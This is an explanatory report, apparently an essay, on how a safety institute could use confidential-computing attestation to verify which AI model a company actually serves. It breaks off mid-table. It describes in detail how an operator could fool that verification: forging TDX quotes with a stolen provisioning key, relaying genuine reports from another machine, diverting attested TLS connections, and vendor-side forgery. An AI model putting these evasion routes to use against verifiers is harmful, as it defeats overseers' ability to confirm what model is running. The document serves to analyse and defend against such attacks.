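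In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also logs all the Google hardware in the service, which should make a machine from elsewhere detectable. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) says that the service replaces its inference software, which runs the model, at short intervals and keeps its attested keys in a separate virtual machine closed to outside input. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the full protections were not in place at the announcement and that Apple planned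 to add them gradually during testing.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep requests private, as Meta did with Private Processing for WhatsApp. None of Apple's five core requirements for Private Cloud Compute concerns how the model behaves. The institute could adopt Apple's log and have every client check the servers, but it would also need to publish the hashes of the models it has tested and have clients accept only those models.

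### The price in speed

Asad and Grunseid measured how much protecting a model server slows it down by running the same eight-GPU server with confidential mode on and off. With the mode on, a well-configured server produced about 1.5% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models write) when a 229-billion-parameter model ran on four GPUs, and about 3% fewer when it ran on eight. Training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they say Nvidia reports similar ones, and they also publish unfavourable results, such as a single GPU losing 34 to 39% of its output with unmodified software.

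Much of the loss comes from sending commands to the GPU. In one test each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the driver and the GPU have to protect it. The software issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds

185 · 12 = 2,220 microseconds

or about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software that bundles the commands together avoids most of this. Encryption of the traffic between GPUs costs more when answers are short. On eight GPUs the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

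Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or how much it slows startup. Loading the weights is certainly slower, because data moved from the processor to the GPU 15 to 19 times more slowly in confidential mode, but a server does that only once. For a company with large data centres, losing a few percent of output is a weak reason to refuse the institute.

### Auditing a model without seeing it

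The example so far assumes that the institute has tested the weights itself and knows their hash. But the company may refuse to hand over the weights, and the institute may want to keep its test questions secret so that the company can't train on them. An audit inside a TEE can satisfy both parties.

In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, a TEE generates a key pair and attests to its public key. The company encrypts the weights to that key, and the institute encrypts its test code and questions to it. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the score. When a server later loads the model, its measured software compares the weights' hash with the one in the statement and stops if they differ. The software can also sign each answer together with the prompt and the model's hash, so a user has proof of what the model wrote.

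The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the same model produced 202 on a rented GPU without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 cost on the GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches a run on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Later figures from Asad and Grunseid suggest that the test itself could run at nearly full speed, although attestation and startup would add to the total.

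The protocol also lets a company audit a compressed copy if the TEE proves that it made the copy from the full model. That proof does not show that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the less compressed version on the GPU scored 58.9%. If the company serves the full model, the institute should audit the full model.

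Imamura applies the same idea to any secret software or data, including model weights. Suppose an auditing program certifies that the weights with hash *h* scored 92 on a benchmark, and the running server reports that it loaded weights with hash *h*. The institute can then conclude that the server loaded the weights that scored 92, without seeing them. It must inspect the auditing program, since an altered program could certify any score. Imamura's prototype does a much simpler task than a model audit, checking Python scripts for security flaws inside an SGX enclave, and the paper reports no overhead measurements.

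A company could run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that the party relying on the audits specify in advance which ones it requires. An audit certificate also depends on the machine that issued it. If Intel carries out a TCB recovery and verifiers stop accepting that machine's security version, somebody has to repeat the audit on an updated machine.

### The same server with one stolen key

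Suppose the company has read the PCK of one of its servers from the memory bus, as Chuang and colleagues did in TEE.fail. It wants to save money by answering requests with a smaller model, which it runs on a computer with no TEE.

The institute connects and sends its random number. A program on that computer generates a connection key and writes a TDX quote with the launch measurement and register values that the institute expects. It fills the free bytes as the genuine server would, including the hash of the tested weights. It doesn't need the weights, because the company already knows their hash. The stolen PCK lets the quote pass verification, even if the institute accepts only the company's listed servers.

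If the institute relies on the virtual machine's software to check the GPUs, the company needs no GPU evidence, because the institute wrongly believes that the virtual machine existed and ran the check. If the institute asks for the GPU reports, the company can pass on genuine ones from another computer, as Chuang and colleagues also demonstrated. Every fact in the table above is now false, even though Nvidia's keys are still secure.

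The institute then receives the smaller model's answers over a connection that appears to end inside the tested system. The company can add any system prompt, load any adapter and keep a copy of every request. Even if the company has split the real model across 16 servers, it needs only one stolen key, which lets it forge the first server's report and with it the claim that the first server checked the others.

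The company could also use the stolen key to forge audits. It could sign a certificate for a test that never ran, with any score it likes, and sign each of the smaller model's answers as if it came from the audited model. Imamura cites TEE.fail in recommending that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, host the machines that perform audits. This would protect the audit certificate, but the company could still forge the report that its own server had loaded the audited weights.

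Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust is a stronger defence, because a forger with Intel's key would also need to defeat the other vendor's root. It works only if the second piece of evidence doesn't depend on the first and the company can't tamper with the second root in a server it owns. At BuilderNet, the second piece of evidence did depend on the first.

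## Genuine reports relayed from another machine

The forgeries described so far needed a stolen key or a flaw in the chip. In a relay attack, an operator instead deceives a verifier by passing on a genuine and accurate report from a different computer.

The company could keep one genuine server running the tested model and put a cheaper computer in front of it. When the institute connects to the cheaper computer, that computer passes the institute's random number to the genuine server and returns the server's quote. The signature is valid, the measurement is right and the random number is fresh. If nothing else in the quote ties it to the institute's connection, the cheaper computer can then answer the institute's questions with a smaller model. This requires no stolen key or interposer, so Intel has nothing to patch.

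### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this problem for TPMs and called it the cuckoo attack. In its example, Alice wants to know whether her PC is infected before she types a password into it. She has a small trusted device, such as a USB fob, that can query the PC's TPM. Malware on the PC forwards her queries to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and contains a genuine TPM. That TPM correctly reports that the second computer is running clean software, so Alice types her password into the infected PC.

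The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help Alice, because it shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM. Parno expressed the situation as a set of logical rules and derived the contradiction that Alice's PC is both trusted and untrusted. He traced this to the rule that accepts a computer's own claim about which TPM it contains.

Cutting the PC's network connection isn't enough to protect Alice, because the attacker owns the second TPM. He can open it, extract its private key and give the malware that key, the certificate and the register values Alice expects. The malware can then imitate the TPM offline.

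She could also insist on a quick answer, since a relayed message has further to travel, but TPMs sign slowly enough to hide the extra delay. TPMs of the time took half a second or more, with wide variation, and current ones are still too slow to reveal a relay. Sending a message 1,000 km along an optical fibre and back takes only about 10 milliseconds, and the delay would be even shorter if the company's two computers were in the same room, as they may be.

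Parno's remedies all let Alice learn the TPM's public key without relying on the PC. He thought a dedicated port wired straight to the TPM would be strongest, but didn't expect manufacturers to build one. They could instead print a fingerprint of the key on the case, or a trusted third party could certify which TPM is in which machine. He pointed out that the third party would have to solve the same problem.

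### A GPU report from another computer

In TEE.fail's dstack test, Chuang and colleagues combined a forged Intel quote with an Nvidia report relayed from another computer. They did not need a stolen Nvidia key, because a GPU's report does not identify the processor or virtual machine using the GPU. A dishonest provider could rent a GPU only long enough to answer a challenge.

Normally the measured software in the virtual machine links the GPU's report to that virtual machine, but a forged Intel quote describes a virtual machine that doesn't exist. Nvidia's signature then shows only that a suitable GPU exists somewhere.

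Each GPU has its own identity key, so the institute could keep a list of the GPUs in the company's servers and refuse reports from any others. This would rule out rented GPUs, but the company could still pass on a report from one of the listed GPUs. To prevent this, the GPU would have to authenticate the processor it works with and include that processor's identity in its report.

### Diverted connections

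The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most web traffic. A server normally presents a certificate for its name and proves that it holds the matching private key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client can also check what software the server runs.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026), Sardar, Moustafa and Aura analysed two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. In both, the server sends the report in place of its certificate, so the client checks what the server runs but no longer whose server it is.

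This allows a diversion attack, in which someone on the network redirects the connection to a different machine that also passes attestation. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a working draft, the attacker needs the attestation key of only one machine, which can be anywhere in the world. A client can restore the lost check by also requiring an ordinary certificate. That would protect the company's customers from outsiders, but it would not address the institute's worry about the company itself, because the certificate would carry the company's name.

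### Seven ways to bind a report, and how they failed

Fixing diversion does not prevent relays. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) started from a protocol in which diversion was already fixed. They studied designs that send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on encryption keys. These designs bind the report to the connection by putting data from the handshake in the report's free bytes. The researchers tested seven choices of data.

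They described each design in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network but can't break the cryptography. For every report *e*, they asked whether the following holds:

if a client accepts *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and a server issued *e* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* = *y*

Suppose a client shares the secret 41 with an attacker, and the attacker shares the secret 77 with the genuine server. If the server's report contains only the client's random number, the attacker can pass it on and the client will accept it. Including a hash of 77 in the report would prevent this, because the client would reject a report that didn't match the hash of its own secret, 41.

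A TLS connection uses several secrets in succession, so the researchers tested three levels. Level 1 is the first secret the two sides agree on, and level 2 is the key that protects the last part of the handshake. Level 3, the one that matters to the client, is the key that encrypts the client's data.

| What the report contains | Where it was used | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing | None |
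| Separate random number for attestation | | None |
| Value derived from the client's first message | | 1 |
| Server's public key | | None |
| Attestation random number and value from the first message | | 1 |
| Attestation random number and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry consortium's prototype | None |
| Attestation random number, public key and value from the first message | A draft submitted to the IETF | 1 |
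| The researchers' own proposal | | 2 |

The tool found relay attacks on all seven designs. This is strong evidence against them because the tool produces each attack, but the models cover only connections in which the server alone proves its identity.

Sardar and his co-authors think level 3 may be impossible to reach with any report sent during the handshake, unless further assumptions are added. This is probably because the data key depends on a hash of every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, including the one that carries the report, and a report can't contain a value computed from itself.

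The institute's own arrangement also fails. Its model server puts a hash of the random number and the server's public key in the report's free bytes, much as Contrast and Cocos AI did. This works only while the connection's private key stays inside the virtual machine. Someone who has that key can obtain a genuine report covering the public key, then use the private key to complete the client's handshake.

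People disagree about how hard it is to get the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a vulnerability database, lists physical access or an advanced side-channel attack as a requirement. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues write in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that the attack can work without physical access. The July slides by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet mention two ways this could happen: a bug in the server's code, or an operator who supplies the key from outside when the server starts. The institute can rule out the second by reading the code, but it can't rule out the company reading the key from the memory bus, as Chuang and colleagues did on AMD hardware.

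The design with only the client's random number is weaker, because the attacker needs no key at all. He just forwards the number.

### Repairs to attested TLS

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype, the editors withdrew the IETF draft, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory. Privasys, another affected company, moved its software to a different design in September.

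The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity, higher than any other confidential-computing attack in Sardar and colleagues' comparison. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is a weak basis for ranking the attacks, though, because TEE.fail and WireTap have no scores. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) stresses that the hardware's root of trust is intact and that only one way of binding reports to connections needs replacing. He is an engineering manager at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the formal analysis supports him on that point.

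The IETF set up the SEAT working group to standardise attestation over secure connections. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, says it is the first in the IETF with formal analysis written into its charter. Two of the drafts it is considering include the server's report in the handshake. A third has the server send the report afterwards, when both sides already have the data key and the report can contain a value derived from the finished connection.

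Sardar and colleagues favour the third draft. Long connections need repeated attestation anyway, so they see a report in the handshake as added complexity with no benefit. They expect that attestation after the handshake can reach level 3, but don't claim to have proved it. Their document is also an individual submission, so it doesn't commit the group.

If they are right, the company could no longer pass off its honest server's report as the cheaper computer's, even with the connection's private key. A stolen PCK would still defeat the new design, because a forger can write the correct value for his own connection into a false quote. The institute therefore also needs to know whether anyone could have tampered with the machine named in the report.

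### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular provider's data centre. Their method uses a TPM that the provider has certified and compares two records of the same startup:

1. The provider's virtual TPM records the firmware, kernel and programs as the virtual machine starts.
2. The TDX module records the same stages in the launch measurement and runtime registers.
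3. The verifier obtains both signed records and checks that they agree.

TPM registers 2 to 5 cover the kernel and its launch options, which TDX covers with a single runtime register. The raw values may differ, so a program inside the virtual machine sometimes has to recalculate them from the startup log. The firmware measurement alone can't distinguish one machine from another because many machines share it.

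A customer who rents a whole physical server can add another check. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology records a measurement of the hypervisor in the physical TPM, and the virtual TPM's signing key works only if the server started the expected hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud. They also proved, in a mathematical model, that the scheme resists an operator who combines valid reports from different machines, even if the host's software is malicious.

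Comparing the registers alone probably would not stop a forger with a stolen PCK. The forger could rent a virtual machine from the same provider, obtain its genuine TPM record and write matching values into a false TDX quote. The verifier should therefore also check that the platform identifier in Intel's certificate belongs to one of the provider's servers. Sakurai notes that dstack's developers have discussed combining the two checks.

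Rezabek and colleagues assume that the provider won't attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation and revenue would outweigh any gain. Their scheme can't detect an attack by the provider, or by a technician who fits an interposer inside the data centre. It also works only with TDX for now. AMD's reports lack the runtime registers, and some clouds run an extra layer of software beneath the customer's system, whose measurements don't match the TPM's. A virtual TPM's signature takes about 300 milliseconds, which is tolerable once per connection.

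### TEE Anchor and lists of approved machines

Sakurai's TEE Anchor doesn't need a TPM. Like Intel's owner endorsements, it relies on certificates that an organisation signs for its own machines, each naming a processor's permanent identifier. Sakurai chose the identifier over the attestation key because the key changes with every security update. The organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

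The check added roughly 5 milliseconds to TDX and SGX verification. This made TDX verification 36% longer when everything ran on the verifier's own machine, but SGX verification only 4.5% longer, because the SGX test included a network call to Microsoft's verification service. Registering a machine took about 6 or 7 milliseconds. Verification for AMD and Arm took less than 10 milliseconds, although the Arm evidence came from an emulator because no suitable Arm hardware was on sale.

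A TEE Anchor certificate shows that an organisation registered a processor, but not where the processor is now. If an employee moves a registered server to an unguarded room, the certificate and the report still match. They also match after the organisation sells the server, until it revokes the certificate. The design also assumes that nobody tampered with the machine before it arrived.

Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also mitigates diversion and relay. He reasons that a diverted connection is dangerous only if it ends at a machine open to physical attack, and that stealing a connection key also requires physical attack. But he excludes keys that leak through bugs in the server's own program, which Sardar and his co-authors consider a realistic way for keys to leak. His conclusion holds for a program without such bugs, but attestation can't show that a program has none.

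Since TEE.fail, some blockchain projects have gone further than checking locations, according to Chuang and colleagues. They are listing individual processors known to be in secure places and allowing only those processors to receive secrets. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has a shared register of this kind, and its members may also attach radio tags that reveal tampering.

The list is reliable only if the inspection that produced it is, and Parno's attack also works against an inspector. Suppose the institute sends someone to the company's data centre to record each server's identifier. If the inspector asks the servers over the network, a server can pass the question to another machine. It would be safer for the inspector to bring a test machine, read each processor's identifier in it, then watch the processor being installed and seal the server. In the August revision of their draft, Sardar,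 Bu and colleagues (2026) list a question from the IETF group that is still open, which is how a verifier would obtain the legitimate identifiers.

### How much trust in the operator returns

Attestation was meant to let a verifier avoid trusting the operator. All these schemes rely on someone to promise that a machine is safe from physical attack, and the verifier can't check that promise remotely.

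This changes what open blockchain networks can offer, since their appeal was that anyone with a valid report could join. Researchers have advised them to stop admitting arbitrary operators, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, treats that advice as an argument against open participation. Phala (2025), the company behind dstack, responded to TEE.fail by conceding that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. It also told customers of its own cloud that they were fully protected and needed to do nothing, but that protection in effect depends on trusting Phala and its data centres again.

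How much the institute can rely on a location certificate depends on who owns the servers. If the company rents them from a large cloud provider, a certificate from the provider is useful evidence, because the company would need help from the provider or one of its staff to get at the hardware. The evidence is weaker if the provider has invested in the company or depends on it for much of its revenue, because the provider then has a financial interest in the company as well as a reputation to protect.

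If the company owns its data centres, the institute needs an independent custodian instead. It can ask less of the custodian than it would have to ask of the company without attestation. The custodian has to keep people away from the hardware and record which processors are inside. It doesn't have to understand the model server, see the weights or monitor the software, because the attestation reports cover those.

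## Dependence on the chip maker's honesty and survival

An independent custodian can keep the company away from its servers, but Intel could forge an attestation report about one of them without physical access to it. Intel certifies the keys, signs the firmware that takes the measurements and decides which machines count as up to date. AMD has the same powers over its own processors. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the vendors' threat models exclude attacks by the manufacturer, its suppliers and anyone powerful enough to coerce them.

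### What a dishonest vendor could do

Intel's managers might decide to cheat, an employee or intruder could misuse the signing systems, or a government could order the company to cooperate. In each case the institute would see the same false evidence.

| What the vendor does | Result | Would the institute notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies a key that exists only in a file | Whoever has the file can sign reports | Only if it accepts a fixed list of platforms and this one isn't on it |
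| Computes a real server's PCK from kept secrets | Forged reports appear to come from that server | No |
| Signs altered microcode with the current version number | The chip can measure or isolate falsely | No, because the report gives the microcode's version and not its hash |
| Signs a false Quoting Enclave | The enclave signs any report it is given | Only if it requires the exact hash of a build that somebody has examined |
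| Leaves a stolen key off the revocation list | The thief's reports keep passing | No, unless someone else publicises the theft |
| Gives one verifier a different revocation list | That verifier accepts machines that others refuse | Yes, if it compares lists with other verifiers |

Revocation lists are easy to compare because each has a number and a date for the next update (Intel, 2020). An omission is much harder to spot if everyone receives the same list.

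The safeguards that limit a thief with a stolen PCK don't work against a vendor with a copy of the fused secrets. A report the vendor forges with those secrets has the correct platform identifier, so a list of approved machines doesn't help. An update doesn't help either, because the vendor can compute the next key as easily as the chip can. Altered microcode is riskier for the vendor because it is a signed file that has to reach the server, and anyone who finds it later can prove who signed it.

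Intel couldn't deceive the institute about the company's model alone, because the forged report has to come from the computer that answers the institute's questions, and the company normally chooses that computer. The institute therefore has to worry about the company colluding with Intel, or with somebody who has access to Intel's keys. A state could arrange this to hide what one of its own companies was running.

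Even a vendor that never lies has an advantage over verifiers, because it learns of flaws long before they do. AMD knew about Fabricked for about eight months before publishing it. During that time, anyone who had seen the researchers' report could have forged attestations from processors that AMD was still certifying. defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023) advises assuming that governments know of undisclosed processor bugs.

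### The secrets Intel keeps

According to older SGX documentation that heise online cites, Intel keeps its copies of the Root Provisioning Keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, in a protected data centre. *Key Derivation* states that an offline facility generates the keys and that Intel stores all of them in secure databases. heise online notes that Intel no longer provides documentation on the Root Provisioning Key.

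Intel needs its copies of the chips' fused secrets so that, after a leak, it can certify each machine's new PCK without also certifying a thief's key. If the machine signed the new key with its old one, a thief who had stolen the old key could do the same. Deriving the new key from a fused secret that has not leaked avoids this problem, but it works only if Intel has the secret too. AMD issues a certificate for each chip at each firmware version, so it must keep either the chips' secrets or public keys it computed in advance.

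Xeon Scalable servers also negotiate platform keys after they leave the factory, and a flag in each server's PCK certificate shows whether Intel's registration service has stored them. An operator can avoid this storage by sending the encrypted platform manifest again whenever it needs a new certificate. The institute could require this so that an intruder would find less to steal in Intel's databases. Intel still has to decrypt the manifest each time, so a flag showing that the keys aren't stored is only Intel's promise to delete them afterwards.

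Intel says it removes all traces of the Root Sealing Key from its systems, and its customer support repeated this to a forum user, essencejay, who had asked how the key stayed private. But *Key Derivation* describes the key as originating inside the processor, in which case Intel's systems should have no traces to remove. The two accounts could both be true if, for example, factory equipment handles the key briefly.

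Intel could forge attestations with the Root Provisioning Key alone. A copy of a processor's Root Sealing Key could also let it decrypt data that enclaves had sealed on the machine's disk, such as the Secret Network's master key. Under EPID, each processor also sent Intel an encrypted backup of its attestation key, in case its owner wiped the disk. Intel held all those backups and could have opened them if it had the sealing secrets.

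No inspection could confirm that a chip maker had deleted its copies of the keys, because a hidden copy could be anywhere. An auditor who watched the production line would learn only about the chips made that day. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre gives a general rule in *Technologiebetrachtung Confidential Computing* that one has to assume components are trustworthy when one can neither prove nor verify their security, and should therefore keep such components as few as possible.

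### Governments and chip makers

The United States could try to legally compel Intel and AMD to cooperate. According to Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot*, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 widened the legal definition of a communications provider, so hardware makers must give American intelligence agencies access even to systems in Europe that a European company runs. That reading is open to dispute because the amendment concerns service providers with access to communications equipment, and a firm that has sold a processor may no longer have access to it. Intel's attestation service would be a more obvious target, since Intel still operates it.

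Techzine also cites John Goodacre, a professor of computer architecture who wrote a risk analysis of business PCs with Intel's management engine. He warns that the engine shares the computer's network addresses, so a firewall can't tell its traffic from the computer's own. His analysis doesn't document anyone using this capability for espionage. France's SecNumCloud scheme has nearly 1,200 requirements and is meant to shield cloud operators from American law, but it doesn't certify the processor.

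In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to proposals in the US Congress to make exported chips report their location, and to claims by American AI specialists that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors or kill switches, and that adding them would create a weakness for hackers to exploit.

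Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to avoid a back door, since it would lose customers everywhere if one were discovered. But it couldn't use an attestation report to prove there isn't one, because its own keys sign the GPU's reports. Gu and colleagues found 1,042 undocumented register locations on an H100, so an outsider would lack the documents needed to rule out a back door, although the locations don't show that one exists.

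In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised. Intel said that the stake was passive and gave the government no board seat or special rights to information. The stake probably changes little for the institute, even though it gives a state with large intelligence agencies a financial hold on the company that certifies the keys. A government that can compel a company by law doesn't need to own part of it, and a passive shareholder can't order anyone to derive a key. Intel may still find it harder to resist a request from an investor whose support it depends on.

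In Europe the argument is about digital sovereignty, which roughly means being able to run important services without depending on foreign companies or governments. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is among those who doubt that confidential computing can provide it, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, which summarises a report in The Register. Sardar (2026), in *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, argues that European sovereignty is already broken because Europeans have to trust chip makers outside Europe. He thinks American sovereignty is broken too, because an attacker can relay a connection to any country.

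Sovereign Cloud Stack (2023), a project for open cloud software, argues that confidential computing can help enforce legal requirements and strengthen a service's sovereignty when the operator implements it well. This is true if the threat is the cloud operator's staff. A hospital in Munich that rents servers from an American cloud gets real protection from curious administrators, but much less from the American government, which has authority over both the cloud company and Intel. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly found that confidential computing alone does not satisfy the part of SecNumCloud that deals with foreign law.

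Apple's rule of two independent roots of trust has the same limit. Intel, Nvidia and Google would have to make separate mistakes for a thief to get through, but all three are American companies, and one government could approach them all. If the institute and the company are in rival countries, they need at least one root that each side trusts the other not to control.

### Products and services that Intel has retired

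Thomas Caspers, the BSI's vice president, defines sovereignty more broadly in SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), asking whether services would remain usable if the underlying conditions changed suddenly. Even an honest vendor can make a service fail that test by discontinuing a product the service depends on.

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 and dropped it from consumer processors in 2021, with the 11th and 12th generations of Core, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. ANSSI notes that manufacturers now restrict confidential computing to servers. A new PC can't provide the attestation that PowerDVD used before releasing Blu-ray keys, and independent researchers can no longer test the current technology on a cheap laptop.

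Intel required a commercial licence from anyone who used its EPID attestation service in a finished product, and it closed the service in April 2025. Only Intel could check EPID reports, so even an uncompromised machine's report could no longer be verified.

Some processors, including one version of Gemini Lake, are past the date until which Intel services them, and Intel warns that such products may no longer receive security updates. A verifier should treat the UpToDate status of such a machine with care. The status shows that the owner has installed the newest version Intel offers, but Intel may never release a newer one for a retired chip.

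### How long the certificates would last

The current scheme would survive Intel's disappearance better than EPID would have. Intel designed it so that verifiers can check reports using certificates and other data they downloaded earlier, though some of these expire sooner than others.

| Item | Valid for | What a strict verifier loses when it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's root certificate | Until 31 December 2049 | The whole chain |
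| Intermediate certificates | About 15 years | Every PCK certificate signed with them |
| PCK certificate | About 7 years | That machine, at that security version |
| Certificate of the key that signs the version lists | About 7 years | Intel's verdict on what counts as up to date |
| Downloaded lists of versions and revoked keys | 30 days | News of flaws and stolen keys |

Suppose Intel shut down its service on 1 January 2028, and the institute had downloaded the lists that day. The lists would expire on 31 January, and a verifier that insisted on unexpired data would then start refusing the company's server. If Intel had certified the server in the middle of 2026, its certificate would still be good for more than five years, until about the middle of 2033.

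The institute could keep using the old lists, since Intel's library doesn't return an error merely because they have expired. It could still establish that a key certified by Intel had signed the report, and that as of 1 January 2028 Intel had neither revoked this key nor published a flaw in this version that counted against it. The measurement and the random number would mean what they did before. The institute wouldn't learn about a key stolen in March or a flaw published in April unless it tracked them itself. It could do part of this by reading researchers' publications and refusing the processors they had broken.

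After the shutdown, the institute couldn't get newly discovered flaws in Intel's processors repaired, because the processors accept only microcode that Intel has signed. It would have to drop one processor family after another as flaws were found. New servers couldn't join, because nobody could certify their keys. A server whose owner replaced a processor or wiped its flash memory couldn't rejoin, since it would have to register with Intel again. For AMD machines, the institute should store each chip's certificate while AMD's server still provides it.

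Intel could cut off a verifier while still in business. It supplies this data under terms of use, according to its page on its certification service, and sanctions or a trade dispute could lead Intel to refuse a particular country. Verifiers elsewhere could pass on copies of the lists, which are safe to accept from anyone because they are signed. An operator in the excluded country would have more trouble, because its machines need new certificates after each update that changes their keys.

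If Intel failed, a buyer or liquidator would take over its root signing key, which verifiers are set to accept until the end of 2049, and its stored Root Provisioning Keys. The institute would then depend on the honesty of an owner it had not chosen. Destroying the keys would be safer for verifiers, but nobody could prove that no copy remained.

### Publishing and reviewing the firmware

If a vendor publishes its firmware's source code, outsiders can look for mistakes and deliberate weaknesses in it. ANSSI asks cloud providers for open firmware that users can compile themselves and get identical bytes, so they can confirm that the published code produced the file on the machine. But a processor checks only the vendor's signature before it accepts an update, so it would load an unpublished version that the vendor had signed. Outsiders also cannot learn anything from the published code about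 the circuits that run it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the vendor. defuse.ca points out that CacheOut describes a leak in a data path Intel had never documented, which the researchers exploited before they understood its cause. Keeping the design secret made their research harder but did not prevent the attack.

Google's security engineers reviewed TDX with Intel's help and in 2023 reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed before it released the feature. This is good evidence that outside review finds real errors, but weak evidence about whether Intel was deceptive, since the reviewers saw only what Intel chose to give them. A review also covers only the version reviewed.

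Formal certification hasn't removed this dependence. According to ANSSI, no processor with these features had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation by October 2025, and the scheme had no standard set of requirements for remote execution to test one against. Certification wouldn't guarantee that a processor is secure either, since a certified STMicroelectronics TPM leaked its key.

### Public logs

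Browsers reject many website certificates that do not appear in public logs, so a certificate authority that issues a false certificate risks exposure. Apple similarly logs the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers. If Intel and AMD had to publicly log every certificate they issued for a chip, the institute could watch for a second certificate that named one of the company's servers at the same security version. It could also question any new certificate for a server that the company had scrapped.

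A certificate for an invented chip would be harder to recognise, because it would look like any other entry in the log and outsiders don't know how many chips Intel has made. The log would not help against a vendor that kept a copy of a real chip's secrets and signed with that chip's key, because this requires no new certificate.

Unmitigated Risk suggests that a certificate authority could run open software on attested hardware, so that outsiders could check its behaviour instead of relying on an annual audit. Intel could do this for its signing service, preferably on another company's processors. Outsiders would then know which program was issuing certificates, but not whether somebody had copied the signing key before the program started.

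### Open designs for roots of trust

Some projects publish their hardware designs too. OpenTitan, which Google started in 2019 with the non-profit company lowRISC, is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a smaller block for manufacturers to build into larger processors, where it measures the firmware at startup and signs reports about it. Anyone can read the circuit descriptions for both, look for back doors and propose corrections. If one manufacturer disappeared, another could make the same design.

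Caliptra also helps protect against a manufacturer that keeps a copy of the factory secret. After delivery, the owner can have random data burned into spare fuses, and the chip mixes this data into some of its keys. The manufacturer can't compute those keys unless it learns the data. In the institute's case, the inspector should supervise the fuse burning, because the company could otherwise pass the data to the manufacturer.

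The institute would still depend on closed hardware for most of what it wants to know. Caliptra can help establish which firmware a processor started with, but the isolation and memory encryption that protect the running model are in the rest of the processor, whose design the vendor does not publish.

Nor does a published design prove that the factory followed it. An inspector can open a chip, photograph its layers and compare them with the design, but this destroys the chip, and some alterations leave the wiring unchanged. Inspectors can therefore examine only a sample. If 1% of a large batch had a visible alteration, the chance of finding at least one altered chip among *n* random ones would be

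1 − 0.99^*n*

or about 63% for 100 chips and 95% for 300. These odds assume that the manufacturer spreads the altered chips at random. A manufacturer that wanted to help only this company would put them only in the servers it was going to receive, and the institute would have to take its samples from the company's own racks.

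## How confidence in attestation changes over decades

The safety institute might still want to check the company's model in 2050. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a reason to think that far ahead in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly. It could also support institutions that would probably pursue those goals for at least millions of years. Anyone who wanted to keep such a system in place, or to stop it changing unnoticed, would need to check whether its copies still matched the original.

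A hash is enough to check a stored file, but a running system needs something like attestation, repeated for as long as it runs. The evidence also has to outlast the chips that produce it.

### Breaks published since 2018

The table lists the main published attacks that exposed a key, forged a report or altered a protected machine. "Software" means the attacker controls the host and needs no extra equipment.

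| Year | Attack | What was lost | Access and cost of parts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
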